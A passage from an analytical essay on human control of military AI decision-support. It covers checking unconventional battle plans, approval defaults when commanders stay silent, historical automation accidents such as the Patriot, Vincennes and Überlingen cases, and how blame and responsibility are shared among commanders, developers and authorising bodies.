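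Pfaff would judge the people and the software together by how well they "fit" their surroundings, meaning whether they notice what matters, form sensible explanations and revise them as events unfold. This advice is useful to a staff that works with a system for months, but less so to a commander with twenty minutes to decide on one plan, because fit becomes visible only over many decisions.

The argument also goes too far if it means that nobody can measure how reliable plans are, since randomised exercises can show whose plans do better on average. Pfaff's distinction is still a good warning about test scores, because a system could be excellent at locating infantry and poor at predicting what they will do, and its recommendation would depend on both.

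### A mathematical proof and a battle plan

In some fields, people can accept a surprising result from an AI without trusting the AI. Suppose an AI writes a proof of a famous conjecture in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. A mathematician may find the proof bizarre and have no idea how the AI came up with it. She can still accept it once Lean has checked every step, provided that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. She doesn't need to rely on the AI's record, its explanation or a second AI's opinion.

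No program can check a battle plan in this way, because the plan's success depends partly on what the enemy does, but many parts of it can be checked.

| Part of the tank plan | How the staff can check it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Few infantry are in the town | Send a drone or a patrol | Infantry may be hiding or may arrive later |
| The tank has enough fuel and ammunition | Compare stocks with expected use | How long the fight will last |
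| The tank arrives in time | Recalculate from the route and speed | When the enemy will finish digging in |
| The plan is lawful | Compare the route and targets with the list of protected sites | Whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive |
| The enemy is taken by surprise | No check is possible beforehand | Nearly everything |

Suppose the route is 4 kilometres long, the tank averages 20 kilometres an hour among the buildings, and the enemy needs another 30 minutes to finish its positions. The tank takes 12 minutes, leaving 18 minutes, which is enough for a drone flight but perhaps not for a patrol on foot. If infantry walk beside the tank at 5 kilometres an hour, the journey takes 48 minutes and the plan fails. An ordinary program can do this arithmetic, and it is unlikely to share the planning software's faults because it works so differently. In the Pacific wargame at the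 Army War College, comparing the AI's plan with the players' stocks should have exposed the plan's flaw almost at once.

Such checks could help a lot. Suppose again that 20 of 100 unconventional plans are bad, and that half of the bad ones contain a checkable fault. If the checks catch all of these and reject no good plans, 80 good plans and 10 bad ones remain. As before, a good plan gains 1 and a bad one loses 3. The average result across the original 100 plans then rises from 0.20 to 0.50 per plan, without anyone judging whether the plans look sensible.

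The 10 remaining bad plans would fail because the enemy, or the commander's own troops, did something the software didn't predict. Explanations and second systems give her little help with these. If she has been fighting the same enemy for a month and thinks its infantry will not run from a single tank, her staff has no way to check whether she is right.

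## What should happen when there is no time to decide

The enemy at the river will finish digging in whether or not the commander has decided. If her staff can't settle her doubt about the tank in time, a rule chosen earlier determines what happens. If she is in the loop, the action needs her approval and doesn't go ahead without it, whereas if she is on the loop, it goes ahead unless she stops it.

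If the commander would make the same decisions under either rule, the two rules give different results only when she doesn't decide in time. Suppose she fails to decide on 10 plans out of 100, and that a good plan again gains 1 and a bad one loses 3. If eight of those ten plans are good, letting them all go ahead gains 2. If only seven are good, it loses 2. The choice of default therefore depends on how good the plans she doesn't decide on are, which may not be clear from the system's overall record.

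How to treat a commander's silence depends largely on why she is silent. If she is absent because she is asleep or wounded, or her radio has failed, her silence has nothing to do with the plan, and the system's usual record is a fair guide. If she is late, the plans affected are the most urgent ones, so the system's record on urgent plans matters most. If she is undecided, she has probably looked at the plan and found something odd about it. In the study of knee scans, the AI was much less accurate when radiologists disagreed with it, and the same may be true of plans that make a commander hesitate. Silence should therefore count as consent more readily when she is absent than when she is undecided, but a simple countdown treats the two alike. A button that stopped the clock would at least let her show that she was undecided rather than absent.

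An enemy can also silence the commander by jamming her radio. This can halt her force if silence counts as a no, or prevent her from correcting a mistake if silence counts as approval.

The meaning of "no" also needs to be defined. The earlier calculations gave the commander's own plan a score of zero, assuming that the infantry would set off if the tank did not. But if she has approved neither plan, both the tank and the infantry wait, which may be worse than either plan.

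### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Air defence crews have faced this choice for decades, because a missile may leave them only seconds to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists three American systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human firing each shot.

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship from missiles that get past its other defences. According to Simpson, an operator can approve each engagement that Phalanx recommends, or let it fire freely at targets between 1.5 and 5.5 kilometres away while she monitors it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses that band in about 13 seconds.

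Aegis combines a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Scharre's *Army of None* describes how the crew can set the system's behaviour for different kinds of threat. The settings range from people controlling each step to a mode called Auto-Special, in which Aegis fires at whatever meets conditions the crew has entered, unless somebody stops it.

The US Army's ground-based Patriot missile system has two modes with opposite defaults, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it will fire unless an operator halts the engagement, though the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

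Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything present during a nuclear war would have been a target. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence what it does. The Army originally advised crews not to use it. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which move too fast for people to manage every step.

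### One button and 1,000 targets

Simpson imagines a future version of Phalanx that must destroy 1,000 attacking drones within five seconds, at ranges of 500 metres or less. The gun keeps firing only while the operator holds down a button, so she is formally in the loop.

The commander has five thousandths of a second for each target, which is too little time to approve or reject any one of them. The gun keeps engaging targets until she releases the button. If she sees something wrong and takes a fifth of a second to react, it will have engaged another 40 by then. Before she presses the button, she therefore has to decide whether the ship is under attack and whether friendly aircraft are nearby.

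Simpson thinks a surprising plan puts a commander in a similar position even when there is no rush. But at the river, a few extra minutes are enough to fly a drone over the town, while a few extra seconds would hardly help the operator with her drones.

### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the battery's crew thought it was heading for them. They queried its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether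 to fire.

The inquiry found many contributing causes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although the battery faced only Iraq's. The Army had trained the battery crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the battery crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

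Commanders responded by keeping the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that by default nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. Less than two weeks later, Hawley writes, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted them prepared in case he decided to fire, but in automatic mode, readying a launcher was enough to make it fire at the track. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

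The official account differs slightly. A Washington Post report from December 2004, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, says Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. In both accounts, the operators accepted a false classification. Hawley adds that the officer didn't know or had forgotten which default was in force. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* warns that no amount of training can make up for displays that obscure what the automation is doing.

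The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Fortunately, no more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of the fight, because such missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to get permission.

Patriot's record in that war can support either default. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in every 20,000. But those two made up 18 per cent of its engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of misclassification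 was likely to kill somebody.

The board wanted operators to have more control, but operators would also have needed more practice. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air. Hawley regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice. The commanding general at the Army's air defence school described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

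Stopping an attack can be hard even when people ordered it, because a ship that has started shooting continues unless someone orders it to stop. The Washington Times (2025) reports that in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18 returning to an American aircraft carrier for an incoming missile and shot it down. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's finding that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, although someone had said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

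### What the Vincennes displayed

The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had trusted their machine less. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed Iran Air Flight 655. The official inquiry doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' account, in which Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. That account would suggest that the crew should have trusted their machine more.

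Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so it could not show the crew that Iran Air Flight 655 was an airliner. It provided measurements, and the crew had to interpret them. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

| | Data recorded by Aegis | What crew members reported |
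|---|---|---|
| **Altitude** | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet when the first missile left | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| **Speed at launch** | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| **Transponder** | Only Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Also a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| **Type of aircraft** | None | F-14, a label the crew had entered |

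An operator did see the Mode II code, once, on a separate indicator. He had selected the aircraft as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, and the indicator kept querying the area around the airfield after the aircraft had left. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and another crew member put that label on the large screen in front of the captain.

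Those large screens could not show altitude, so operators had to read it from small displays at their consoles. The petty officer who kept reporting that the aircraft was descending had a display that would have shown it climbing. The Navy's medical experts thought that, under stress, he had unconsciously made the data fit the attack he expected. The captain's air defence adviser passed the reports on without looking at his own display. Another officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him but was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. He had known of the approaching aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire.

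The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude would have settled whether to fire, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and this one was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe had at first told the public the aircraft was diving.

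Fogarty's view is plausible, but Aegis had not made a recommendation for anyone on the Vincennes to overrule. The crew misread some of its data and ignored the rest. The case is therefore good evidence that people under pressure can fail to see what is on a screen, but weak evidence about whether a commander should follow a plan she dislikes.

In both the Kuwait and Vincennes cases, the crew took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility. In Kuwait a transponder failed to reply, and in the Vincennes case a pilot failed to answer the radio. The captain of the Vincennes was in the loop, and no missile would have been launched if he had done nothing. Petrov had waited for more evidence, but the captain expected an attack within minutes and couldn't wait, so he treated an unidentified aircraft as an enemy.

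### The collision over Überlingen

Civil aviation has given a machine priority over people in one narrow situation. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates whether any of them is on a collision course. If a collision is close, the system commands the pilots to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

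On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller working that airspace noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the Boeing's told its crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing that the Boeing was also descending. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

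The Tupolev's crew had less than a minute to choose between conflicting instructions from a human controller and a machine. German investigators found that the rules for such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, made clear that pilots must follow the machine's command even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once pilots report such a command, the controller must stop trying to change their flight path.

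The rule makes sense even if the machine's commands are no better than the controller's. Either aircraft could have climbed, as long as the other didn't. Two crews who each tossed a coin to choose up or down would pick the same direction half the time. The coordinated commands prevent this, but only if neither crew does the opposite of what its system commands. The Boeing's crew obeyed its system and still collided with an aircraft whose crew had not.

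Even with a clear rule, pilots sometimes respond to the machine's commands late, too weakly or not at all, according to monitoring by Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. In most aircraft the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves, so if they do nothing, the command is not carried out, even though the machine has priority. Some newer Airbus aircraft avoid this problem by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre.

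### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The US Air Force has gone further and, since 2014, has fitted many of its F-16 fighters with an automatic system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the ground. If the aircraft is about to crash and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre, and the system returns control to her once the danger has passed.

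The Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system rightly acts unless the pilot stops it, because pilots who fly into the ground are often unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn and could not have responded to a warning. The system recovered his aircraft while his instructor was shouting at him over the radio. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

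The designers also had to keep the system from interfering when fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so it waits until almost the last moment at which it can still prevent a crash. A conscious pilot would nearly always have pulled up by then, so failing to do so is good evidence that the pilot needs help. A commander's silence about the tank is much harder to interpret.

### What a battle plan lacks

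Each of these two aviation systems has a narrow task and a response that engineers have tested many times. Their commands are sometimes unnecessary, but the usual result is a brief change of height. When two machines are involved, they also coordinate. These features make it reasonable to give the machine priority.

| | Airliner collision avoidance | F-16 ground avoidance | Patriot in 2003 | The tank plan |
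|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow task** | Yes | Yes | Yes for ballistic missiles, less so among friendly aircraft | No |
| **Tested response** | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, because the plan is new |
| **Coordination between machines** | Yes | Not needed | Poor | Possible within the force, but not with the enemy |
| **Harm from acting wrongly** | Usually small | Usually small | Dead aircrew | A lost tank and crew |

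The plan could meet one condition in part. If software were coordinating twenty units, a commander who changed her part of the plan could ruin everyone else's, much as the Tupolev's descent undid the Boeing's. If artillery were about to shell the road her infantry would use, for example, she would have a strong reason to follow the plan, or at least to warn the others before departing from it. But this argument supports any coordinated plan, including one drawn up by a human staff, and gives her no reason to believe that the tank will get through the town.

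The other conditions are harder to meet. An F-16 needs to do the same thing every time it gets too close to the ground, and engineers can test that over many kinds of terrain. But software that suggests unconventional plans is useful because it proposes something different each time. An enemy also can't change the laws of flight, but he can move his infantry into the town if he guesses that the tank is coming.

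The tank plan should normally not go ahead without the commander's approval. The infantry should have standing orders to leave at a fixed time unless she has approved the tank, so that her indecision doesn't hold up both plans. But a commander whose headquarters is close to being surrounded may do better to decide beforehand that the software's plan goes ahead by default.

She may also be able to choose a default that commits her to less. The tank could drive to the edge of the town and wait, which would save some of the time she spends deciding and still let her call it back. Commanders wanted something similar from Patriot when they put its launchers on standby, but the order that readied the launchers also made them fire. The order to approach the town must therefore be separate from the order to enter it.

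## Who answers for following or overruling the machine

A commander deciding whether to send the tank knows she may have to explain the result afterwards. If the blame she can expect doesn't match the harm the army can expect, she may choose what is safest for her career over what is best for the campaign.

### Blame in the four outcomes

If the commander sends the tank and enemy infantry destroy it, she will have lost it in a place where she was trained never to send one, and she can tell the inquiry only that the software recommended it. If the tank gets through, she will get some credit, although her colleagues may give most of it to the software.

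If she sends infantry and they arrive too late, she loses the bridge, but every officer at the inquiry would have used the same method. If the software was wrong and the infantry clear the town in the usual way, few people will notice that she saved a tank.

After a commander rejects a plan, there can still be some evidence of whether the software was right. If the plan assumed that a town was empty, soldiers who enter the town will find it empty or be ambushed, which shows whether the assumption was correct. But somebody has to compare their report with the recommendation the commander rejected.

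Following even a good system is therefore risky for her. If its strange plans succeed four times in five, a commander who follows five of them has a 67 per cent chance of at least one failure, and one who follows twenty has a 99 per cent chance. A colleague who refuses all twenty may never face an inquiry, even though the army would have gained on average from following them, given the stakes used earlier.

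An army can also push its commanders to comply with the machine. Suppose approving a recommendation takes one click, while refusing it takes ten minutes of written justification. An officer who refused ten recommendations a day would spend an hour and forty minutes explaining why. Her explanations would also stay on file, so an inquiry would find them if her own plan failed. If she approved bad advice, she could say that anyone would have done the same. An army that wants honest doubts would have to require reasons for approvals as well as refusals.

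Doctors already worry about being blamed both for overruling an AI and for following it. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, some feared legal trouble if their judgement departed from the AI's. One psychiatrist expected that a colleague who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died.

### Simpson's case for absolving the commander

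Simpson would not blame a commander who uses an approved system as directed. The commander can judge the system only by its general reliability, and establishing that is mainly the job of the people who developed, bought and approved it. Simpson therefore places responsibility for a failed plan mainly with the authorising body, the office that tests a system, approves its use and sets the conditions.

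Simpson applies this to ordinary recommendations too, and accepts that a commander who escapes blame also loses her claim to praise. Militaries have long celebrated leaders such as Napoleon and Nelson for their instinctive grasp of a battle. Simpson expects a "post-heroic era" in which soldiers at the front still need courage and leadership, but higher headquarters no longer produce heroes.

On this account, somebody is always responsible, even if nobody deserves blame. A plan with a 4 per cent risk of losing the tank will lose it one time in 25, even if everyone does their job well.

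The problem is that Simpson also claims commanders have a duty to follow a system their military knows to be better. Together, the two claims would make a commander answer for refusing a recommendation but not for following it, so one who cared about her career would almost never refuse. She would still have to check that the system suited the situation, but she would have little reason to check carefully. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a similar worry among military ethicists, that soldiers who can blame their technology will take less care to prevent mistakes.

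The authorising body could also shift the blame back to commanders. Suppose it directs them to approve a recommendation only after satisfying themselves that it is sound. A commander who can't assess the tank plan can't obey that direction, so every failure becomes her fault. Simpson's transfer of responsibility works only if she can follow the directions. She could follow, for example, a direction not to use the system with drone pictures more than six hours old.

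### Responsibility that a commander cannot delegate

Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that a commander can delegate the execution of a task but never the responsibility for it. Under US Navy Regulations, a captain is responsible for her ship even while she is asleep, and the Navy can relieve her of command after a negligent collision that she never saw. Filler warns that AI can become a "moral car wash", in which leaders pass a decision through confidence scores and procedures until the violence no longer feels like their own.

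The comparison with the captain supports Filler's argument less than it seems to. Filler explains that the Navy removes captains who fail to build an organisation that can act responsibly without constant supervision. A captain trains her officers and can correct them, but the commander at the river did not build, choose or test the software. The officer most like the captain may therefore be the head of the authorising body.

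Filler also holds commanders responsible for refusing to use AI. A commander who chooses a slower or less precise human process when a tightly constrained AI system could reasonably be expected to spare civilians accepts harm that she could have avoided. This removes the one-sided incentive in Simpson's account, because she has to answer for her choice whether she uses the system or refuses it.

Additional Protocol I of 1977 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to verify their targets and take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. These duties still apply when the software has been approved, but the time available affects what is feasible. The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian officer who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's system,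 which she didn't build and can't fully audit. She still answers under Australian law, whatever standard the ally built into the tool.

"Command responsibility" also has a narrower legal meaning, which concerns crimes by subordinates. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol, commanders must act to prevent breaches of the law. A superior can be responsible for failing to take feasible steps to stop a subordinate's breach if she knew about it or had information that should have led her to conclude it was happening. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the knowledge requirement for a military commander is that she knew or "should have known" about the crimes.

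This doctrine doesn't fit a bad recommendation well, because software is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. It fits better when a general does nothing after learning that his officers are knowingly attacking targets without the required checks. What commanders knew about old data before the strike at Minab would matter under either set of rules.

Much of the tank case falls outside these rules. They would apply if the tank shelled a house with a family inside, but the duty to take precautions protects civilians, not the attacker's own soldiers. If the crew die, the army has to judge the decision by its own standards. Judging the commander by what officers usually do would rule out every unconventional plan in advance, whereas under a standard of reasonableness she could cite the system's record in her defense.

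### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people can wrongly hold a person responsible for an action when they had little control over the machine involved. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technological system. An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car.

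Simpson imagines a Phalanx operator with one button and 1,000 drones to stop. Simpson points out that putting a sailor in that position could be useful to a military, because it could hold her liable for illegal or embarrassing strikes and avoid corporate responsibility. Simpson calls this exploitative because the sailor has neither the time nor the information to make a real decision.

Armies don't always blame the operators. US Central Command, for example, found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. And a person who is blamed after a machine fails isn't always a scapegoat. A commander with half an hour, a drone and the authority to wait has real control over whether the tank goes. How much she can fairly be held responsible for depends on what she could have found out and changed in the time she had.

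### How people judge those who reject AI advice

Two medical experiments come closest to the tank decision because their advice was sometimes unconventional by professional standards. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system in routine use at the hospital recommended either the standard drug dose of 900 milligrams or a nonstandard dose of 4,500. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

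*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and added Germans. The study included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts, while American courts commonly use juries.

| Average rating of the doctor's decision | Accepts standard advice | Rejects standard advice | Accepts nonstandard advice | Rejects nonstandard advice |
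|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US public, 2020** | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| **US public, 2023** | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| **German public, 2023** | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| **German physicians, 2023–24** | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

Rejecting nonstandard advice meant giving the usual treatment, but this gave doctors little or no protection. In the newer samples, people judged accepting and rejecting such advice about equally reasonable, although the researchers' test for "equal" allowed a gap of up to half a standard deviation. In 2020, Americans had rated accepting it somewhat more reasonable.

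This is mildly reassuring for a commander who follows a strange plan, since an inquiry by fellow officers would resemble the panel of physicians. But the experiments measure blame only in cases that are judged, and Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had certainly caused the harm. In war, nobody can be that sure that rejecting the tank plan lost the bridge, and there may be no inquiry at all. A commander could therefore still be safer refusing the plan.

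A person can be more likely to be held liable if they are known to have disagreed with a machine that turned out to be right. In a 2025 experiment, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that for a missed brain bleed, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. A summary by AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, gives the last figure as 72.9 per cent, falling to 48.8 per cent when jurors learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false.

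The AI had identified a bleed, which is ordinary advice, and these jurors knew it had been right. Still, the result suggests that an inquiry into a commander's refusal of a system's plan should hear how often that system's unconventional plans fail before judging the commander.

Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later mock trial that the same research group ran with nearly 300 jurors. Some jurors heard about a radiologist who read a scan only after the AI had flagged it, and others heard about one who read it twice. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). A commander could similarly protect herself by writing down her own plan before looking at the machine's, though the experiment with veterinary radiologists suggests that the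 army could lose some good advice as a result.

### Blame in military experiments

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, describes an experiment in which people read about a drone strike that would stop a suicide bombing but might kill a child. Commanders and lawyers had approved the strike, and a human pilot or an artificial agent then launched or cancelled it. Most participants wanted it to go ahead. On a scale of 0 to 100, they blamed an ordinary human pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching. When the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide, the gap was 8.5 points, but the difference between the two gaps narrowly missed statistical significance.

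The approval came from human superiors, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge an officer who defied a machine. It does suggest that a commander could face less blame for refusing if she is explicitly told beforehand that she may.

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. When a drone mistakenly killed civilians, respondents blamed its operator less if the drone was more autonomous. This is some evidence that the public doesn't always treat the nearest human as a moral crumple zone. An army might judge the operator differently, because it has a costly weapons programme to protect.

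People who supervise machines may also feel less responsible themselves. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left each person with six, four, two or one possible actions, and in the last emergency every action led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the AI's developer, so people with one option did not simply shift their responsibility to the developer.

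A headquarters might preserve a commander's sense of responsibility by showing her the tank and infantry plans side by side. But Faas and colleagues warn against pseudo-choices. If nobody could carry out the second plan, showing it to her would only make her feel responsible for a decision she hadn't really made. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) raises the related concern that people can feel too responsible for technology that is one part of a complex system.

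### Who could answer for the tank

Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that accountability should extend to engineers, procurement officers and senior leaders as well as commanders. Military justice already distinguishes between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply the same distinctions to these other groups. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith would face different consequences from one who ignored a known fault.

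A British training case, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, divides responsibility for an imagined strike in which flawed data about civilian movements lead to heavy casualties. The developer is responsible for the system's accuracy, and the military organisation for training and guidelines. Commanders remain "ultimately accountable" for their actions. That phrase could shift the others' share of responsibility onto the commander. If nothing on her screen revealed the flaw and she had no time to look further, holding her accountable for it would put her in the moral crumple zone.

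A person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. If a developer hid a fault and a commander ignored a warning, each can answer fully for that failure. But neither may be held responsible when each can blame the other and nobody has settled who was supposed to do what. In the tank case, it would be fair to divide responsibility according to what each person could know and change.

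| | Could fairly answer for | Should not answer for |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | A simulator that lets tanks drive through rubble at road speed | Use of the system in conditions the developer had clearly excluded |
| **Authorising body** | Approving the system without testing its unconventional plans, or issuing directions nobody can follow | A commander who ignores workable directions |
| **Commander** | Sending the tank after hearing that the bridge no longer matters, or skipping a drone flight she had time for | A software fault she had no means of detecting |
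| **Operator who runs the system** | Entering the wrong location, or failing to pass on a warning that the pictures are old | The commander's choice of plan |

Suppose the tank gets stuck in rubble and the enemy destroys it. If the simulator was at fault, the developer has to explain why nobody caught the error, and the authorising body has to explain why it never tested the system in a ruined town. If the pictures were two days old and the operator dismissed the warning, the operator has to answer for that, and so does anyone who taught operators to dismiss such warnings. If enemy infantry had hidden so well that no reasonable check would have found them, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The authorising body would still have to give the crew's families an explanation and reconsider its estimate of the risk.

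The same division of responsibility applies when the commander refuses the plan and loses the bridge. She should answer for her reason, judged by what she knew at the time. A telephone call about a change of orders would be a good reason. The plan's unfamiliarity alone would be a poor one if the army had shown her that the system's strange plans usually worked in similar conditions. If the army had never shown her how those plans performed, the authorising body would have more to explain than she would.

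Investigators will still find it easiest to question the commander, because the developer's choices may be years old, the officials who approved the system may have changed posts, and the test results may be secret. A detailed log helps investigators reconstruct how the system reached its output. Filler calls this ability traceability and distinguishes it from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. The log can show that the software assumed the town was empty, but somebody still has to ask the developer and the authorising body why the commander never saw that assumption.

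## How a chain of command can organise the decision

A commander is more likely to learn that the software has assumed a town is empty if someone at her headquarters is responsible for telling her. Balis and O'Neill think armed forces neglect arrangements like this. They call the organisation the hardest and arguably the most important part of trusting military AI, and they don't expect more oversight of the technology alone to prevent misuse.

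### Sorting decisions in advance

A headquarters first has to decide which recommendations need the commander. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by level for the Brazilian armed forces. In administrative work, the software could gather non-sensitive data and write reports fairly freely. At the operational level, it could propose courses of action, subject to the commander's approval. At the tactical level, it could only give alerts and suggestions, and people would directly control anything that affects weapons. The design is conceptual and has not been trialled.

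Sorting decisions by level is simple, but moving a drone to get a better view and sending a tank into a town are both tactical decisions, and only the drone is easy to call back. The article in The Cove proposes a finer grid for targeting, with five phases, three tempos and three roles for the AI, and leaves the Australian defence department to write a rule for each of the 45 combinations. The grid doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do or whether anyone could reverse it.

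A brigade at the river could manage with four classes based on stakes, reversibility and time.

| Kind of decision | Example | Who may accept | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Moving a drone to watch the far bank | The software, while a duty officer watches | The drone moves |
| **Costly, with time to check** | Sending the tank when the enemy needs two more hours | The commander, after a check | The infantry leave at a fixed time |
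| **Costly, with no time to check** | Sending the tank when she has two minutes | The commander | The tank does not enter the town |
| **Could lose the whole force** | Committing the last reserve | The commander and her superior together | The reserve stays where it is |

These defaults suit a force that can safely wait. CSET, the Georgetown centre, recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their staff may use decision-support software, and prepare to adjust its settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. A general whose brigades are close to being surrounded might reverse the third default.

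The software should not decide how much checking a plan gets. That depends on when the enemy is expected to finish digging in, so an intelligence officer should confirm the software's estimate of that deadline or replace it. If the estimate is an hour too early, a plan that the staff had time to check goes through unchecked.

### Who may accept, overrule, refer or suspend

The commander should be able to overrule the software without proving it wrong, but she should have to give her reason in a sentence. Her staff can then tell whether she has information the software lacks or merely finds the plan unfamiliar.

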